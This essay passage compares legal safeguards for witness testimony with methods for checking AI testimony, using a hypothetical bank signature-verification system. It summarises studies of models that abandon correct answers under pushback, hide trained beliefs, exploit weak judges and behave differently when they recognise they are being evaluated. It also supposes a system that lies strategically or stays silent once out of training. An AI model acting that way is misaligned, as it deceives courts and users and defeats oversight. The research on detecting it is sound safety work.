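| Corroboration | Checking the claim without the model | Yes | Inference |

"Inference" means that the parallel follows from comparing research on witnesses with research on AI, and that the AI researchers did not propose it.

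### Keeping the first answer

Feedback from a police officer can make a witness more confident, and Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* that a language model can become more confident just from seeing its own earlier answer. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again, either showing or hiding the first answer. Sometimes the second prompt also said that another model, which the researchers had invented, agreed or disagreed, and gave that model's accuracy. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options.

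The main model, Gemma 3 12B, had almost exactly the right level of confidence when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice. When the answer was visible, its confidence was 21 percentage points too high, although it had received no new information. This resembles the commitment effect in witnesses who see the same suspect twice.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice changed it by roughly the right amount. The model usually switched sides if its initial confidence was below 77% and an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed. It should have ignored that adviser, because 50% accuracy is no better than chance when there are two options.

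A challenge can still do some good, because some first answers are wrong. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons when challenged, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a)c − ak

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) uses this reasoning to show that pushback helps only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), because a model that is better at a task has more right answers to lose. When the models could reply at full length, only one combination of model and test appeared to lose accuracy, and chance could explain that loss. Even then, two small models abandoned 11.3% and 12.8% of the right answers they had first given with at least 90% confidence.

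A model's testimony has to be recorded before the first challenge. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) describes eight models that were repeatedly pressed to adopt a particular answer. In 84% of the cases where a model had adopted that answer by the last turn, the shift began right after the first push.

In the signature case, the system might first say that the signatures "probably" match, then say it is certain after a bank employee replies that the fraud team thinks so too. With a saved log, the court could see the first answer. It could also ask a copy of the system that has no memory of the conversation.

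None of this helps if the system lies and says "certain" from the start. It could also feign doubt at first and then appear to be persuaded by the employee, though a court that relied on the first answer would then give its evidence less weight.

### Asking without revealing the wanted answer

A lineup administrator who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't hint at him. The equivalent for an AI system is a question that doesn't suggest an answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) shows why this matters. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

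| What the user did next | Right answers lost, out of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, out of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked again | 5 | 0 |
| Said the answer was correct | 8 | 2 |
| Said "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| Stated a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |

When the user stated the right answer, the model corrected 57 of its 81 errors. It therefore tended to adopt whatever answer the user named, right or wrong. Vague objections that named no alternative also did a lot of harm. Tran's prompts mostly asked for brief answers, which may explain why pushback did more harm here than in *Room to Reconsider*, where reply length made a large difference. The other models Tran tested also corrected many more errors when the user named the right answer than when the user only asked again, but some were much less likely to give up a right answer under pushback.

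The bank should therefore not ask the system to "confirm" a match. It could also borrow the idea of lineup fillers. An employee who doesn't know which signature is in dispute would show the system a genuine signature, along with the disputed one and five imitations by people unconnected to the case. The system would identify which of the six, if any, the same person wrote. If it were guessing, it would pick the disputed signature only about one time in six. The imitations would have to be good, since a practised forgery would stand out among clumsy ones.

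This works against a system that flatters its user, because the system can't tell which answer the user wants. A system with its own reason to favour the bank would have to find out which signature was disputed. It might learn this from a file name, a bit of the loan form left around the signature, or the bank's emails if it had access to them.

### Follow-up questions

Cross-examination can expose a lying witness, but an AI system may be able to defend a false story well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models arguing for falsehoods were as persuasive as models arguing for the truth when listeners started with little confidence. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive to listeners who were already confident of the truth. Most jurors know little about handwriting, so they would be in the less confident, more vulnerable group.

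In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether follow-up questions can expose a model's lie without anyone having to believe the answers. They asked the model whether it had lied and examined its internal activity as it answered yes or no. They compared this with examining internal activity during the original answer, and with looking for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

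The researchers first tested the detectors on models instructed to lie. They then trained 13 models to hide something and deny it when asked. One treated every user as a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it held the hidden belief. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.50.

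| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity after "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Internal activity during the original answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The direct question remained somewhat useful on the trained liars, while the other two methods were close to useless. An AI judge that read these models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

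Indirect questions sometimes revealed a belief that a model denied when asked directly. One of the models that denied knowing the user's gender used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. The better pair of these models acted on the hidden belief in 78% of new situations, including those where the belief appeared only in their reasoning. Cross-examiners do the same when they ask about something the witness has not thought to hide.

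A lawyer could ask the signature system to measure the slant, spacing and pen lifts of each signature separately, before mentioning a match. To lie, the system would then have to falsify measurements that anyone could repeat with a ruler.

The internal detectors would be harder to use in court because they need the developer's cooperation. Cooney and colleagues also didn't test the detectors on models trained to evade them. Some of the backdoored models that Asad and colleagues studied reported high belief in their false answers, so asking such a model about lying might reveal nothing.

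### Debate between models

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), questioning a single AI system has the same structure as what researchers call consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer while a less capable judge asks it questions. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI, a second model argues for the other side.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compared debate with consultancy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges answered questions about a science fiction story that only the arguing models could read. In consultancy, a single expert model argued to the judge, and it argued for the wrong answer half the time.

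| Judge | No help | One expert, with questions | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% right | 88% right |
| Language models | 48% right | 54% right | 76% right |

More persuasive experts improved the AI judges' accuracy when they debated an opponent, but reduced it when they argued alone.

These judges depended on the debaters for facts. In later experiments where the debaters had no secret text to quote, the gains were smaller or less consistent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people judge claims about unfamiliar technologies, and arranged for about half of these people to start with a mistaken general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone expert left it about the same. The people who were most confident after a debate were right more often.

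An accuracy of 57.6% is still little better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges, hoping a jury would be harder to fool. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges gained much less from debate. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, from 85.3% to 78.9%.

How a judge handles objections seems to matter a great deal. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave AI judges a proposed solution to a coding or logic problem, along with comments from a critic who was free to agree with it. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections.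 In the other two, the judge tended to treat the objections as testimony and summarise them.

Nearly all the benefit came from a single independent critique. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and letting the judge ask questions made none in preliminary tests. If this holds in court, debate is more like calling an opposing expert who has examined the same signatures than having a lawyer ask the first expert more questions.

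Debate also rewards persuasive skill. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, fallacies, or early emphasis on a favourable point. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The researchers used only techniques that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric might have less effect. However, a system trained against a judge would similarly keep the techniques that worked.

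In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a critic argued that its solutions were wrong and a weaker AI judge decided between them. Without a word limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length. When critiques were limited to 150 words, the judge stayed reliable for much longer during training than it did without a critic, and the solver's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

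In the signature case, a second system could argue that the signatures don't match and point to a break in one letter, which jurors could check on an enlarged image. If the argument relied on a statistic that only software can compute, jurors would have to choose between two claims they couldn't check. The second system should also come from another developer, because two copies of one model may miss the same forgery and may share any hidden objective.

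### Training against confident errors

Developers can penalise an AI system for any confident error, including honest errors that perjury law doesn't punish. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed using the Brier score as part of a language model's reward.

Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence *r*. If its true chance of being right is *p*, it expects to earn

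p² − (r − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model scores highest by reporting its confidence honestly, but it now also gains points by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A signature system that is 80% sure would have an expected score of 0.64 points if it reported 80% confidence and 0.60 if it reported certainty.

That difference is small enough for another incentive to outweigh. If the system also earns *w* × *r* for sounding sure, perhaps because users give confident answers better ratings, its best report becomes

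r = p + w/2

With *w* at 0.4, a system that has 80% confidence in an answer does best by reporting 100%. Developers would have to remove that incentive or increase the Brier penalty.

This training is less effective on a system with its own objective. Such a system could report honest probabilities on training questions, where every error is penalised, but exaggerate its confidence in a lawsuit when nobody may ever learn who signed the guarantee.

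### Training to confess

OpenAI has tried nearly the opposite of a perjury penalty. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a report after its answer. The report states which instructions the model was supposed to follow, whether it followed them, and what it was unsure about. A separate scoring model rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where culprits can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained from the offence.

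In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote false word counts after its sentences, then admitted in the confession that the first sentence didn't appear to have 12 words. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This figure seems to count all runs, including those without misconduct. If so, and if the model misbehaved in 20% of runs, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases.

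OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model's main answers increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to earn the separate reward for confessions.

Most of the missed confessions occurred because the model failed to detect that it had broken an instruction. The signature system might therefore report that it had skipped a comparison or had been instructed to find a match. But it would not report being fooled by a good forgery, because it would not have detected the error.

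OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept, and it protects confessions only during training. In court, the bank could lose its evidence if the system confessed, so a system trying to help the bank win would have a reason to stay silent if it could tell that it was no longer in training.

### Error rates at each level of confidence

The counterpart of an expert's track record is the system's error rate at each level of stated confidence, as in the voice-comparison example.

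Suppose the developer tests the signature system on 1,000 genuine pairs and 1,000 forgeries. The system reports a "certain" match for 600 of the genuine pairs and 6 of the forgeries. The conclusions these results support depend on the case.

| Forgeries | Share of disputed signatures that are genuine | "Certain" matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Like those in the test | Half | 99% |
| Like those in the test | A quarter | 97% |
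| Skilled enough to fool the system ten times as often | A quarter | 77% |

A test that used strangers' careless imitations would be little evidence of how well the system could detect a forgery by a relative who had practised the signature for weeks. The court would also need new results whenever the developer updated the system. To replace "certain" with "99.9% sure", the developer would need about 3,000 "certain" reports without an error to show that an error rate above 0.1% was unlikely.

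Error rates from testing reveal overconfidence, whatever its cause, as long as the system behaves the same way in court, but a strategic system might not. Shi and colleagues cite research by Fan and colleagues in which leading models changed their behaviour when they recognised that they were being evaluated. A system could report honestly on test signatures but lie about the signature on a large guarantee.

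The bank could make this harder by routinely mixing signatures of known origin into its real work, using the same forms and file names. Each lie would then risk detection. But a system that lied about one signature in 10,000 would probably still go unnoticed.

### Checking the claim without the model

A witness's story is easier to believe when independent evidence supports it. If a bank claims that a man signed a form on a particular day, his phone records may show that he was abroad, or a branch video may show him holding a pen. This evidence has the same value whether the AI system is honest, mistaken or lying.

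A person should compare an AI system's claim with the evidence directly, because giving the system the evidence and asking it to reconsider is less reliable. Tran tried the latter with questions that four small models kept getting wrong. One retrieved sentence corrected 67 to 76% of these errors if it contained the answer, but at most 16% if it didn't. A sentence without the answer also made models abandon up to 70% of their right answers.

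The system should not choose the evidence either. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software checked that each debater's quotations appeared in the story, which prevented invented quotations but not selective ones. A system comparing signatures could truthfully point out four matching letters and leave out a fifth that doesn't match. Shi and colleagues found that only three of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed touched on statements that are true but misleading.

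An independent handwriting examiner could help if she didn't know the system's answer. Suppose she reports a match for 90% of genuine signatures and 10% of skilled forgeries. In the hardest case in the table, where the system's "certain" answers are right 77% of the time, her agreement would raise the chance that the signature is genuine to about 97%. This assumes that she and the system err independently, although a very good forgery might fool both. If she simply deferred to the system, the chance would stay at 77%. If the court suspected the system of lying and ignored it, her evidence alone would still put the chance at 75%.
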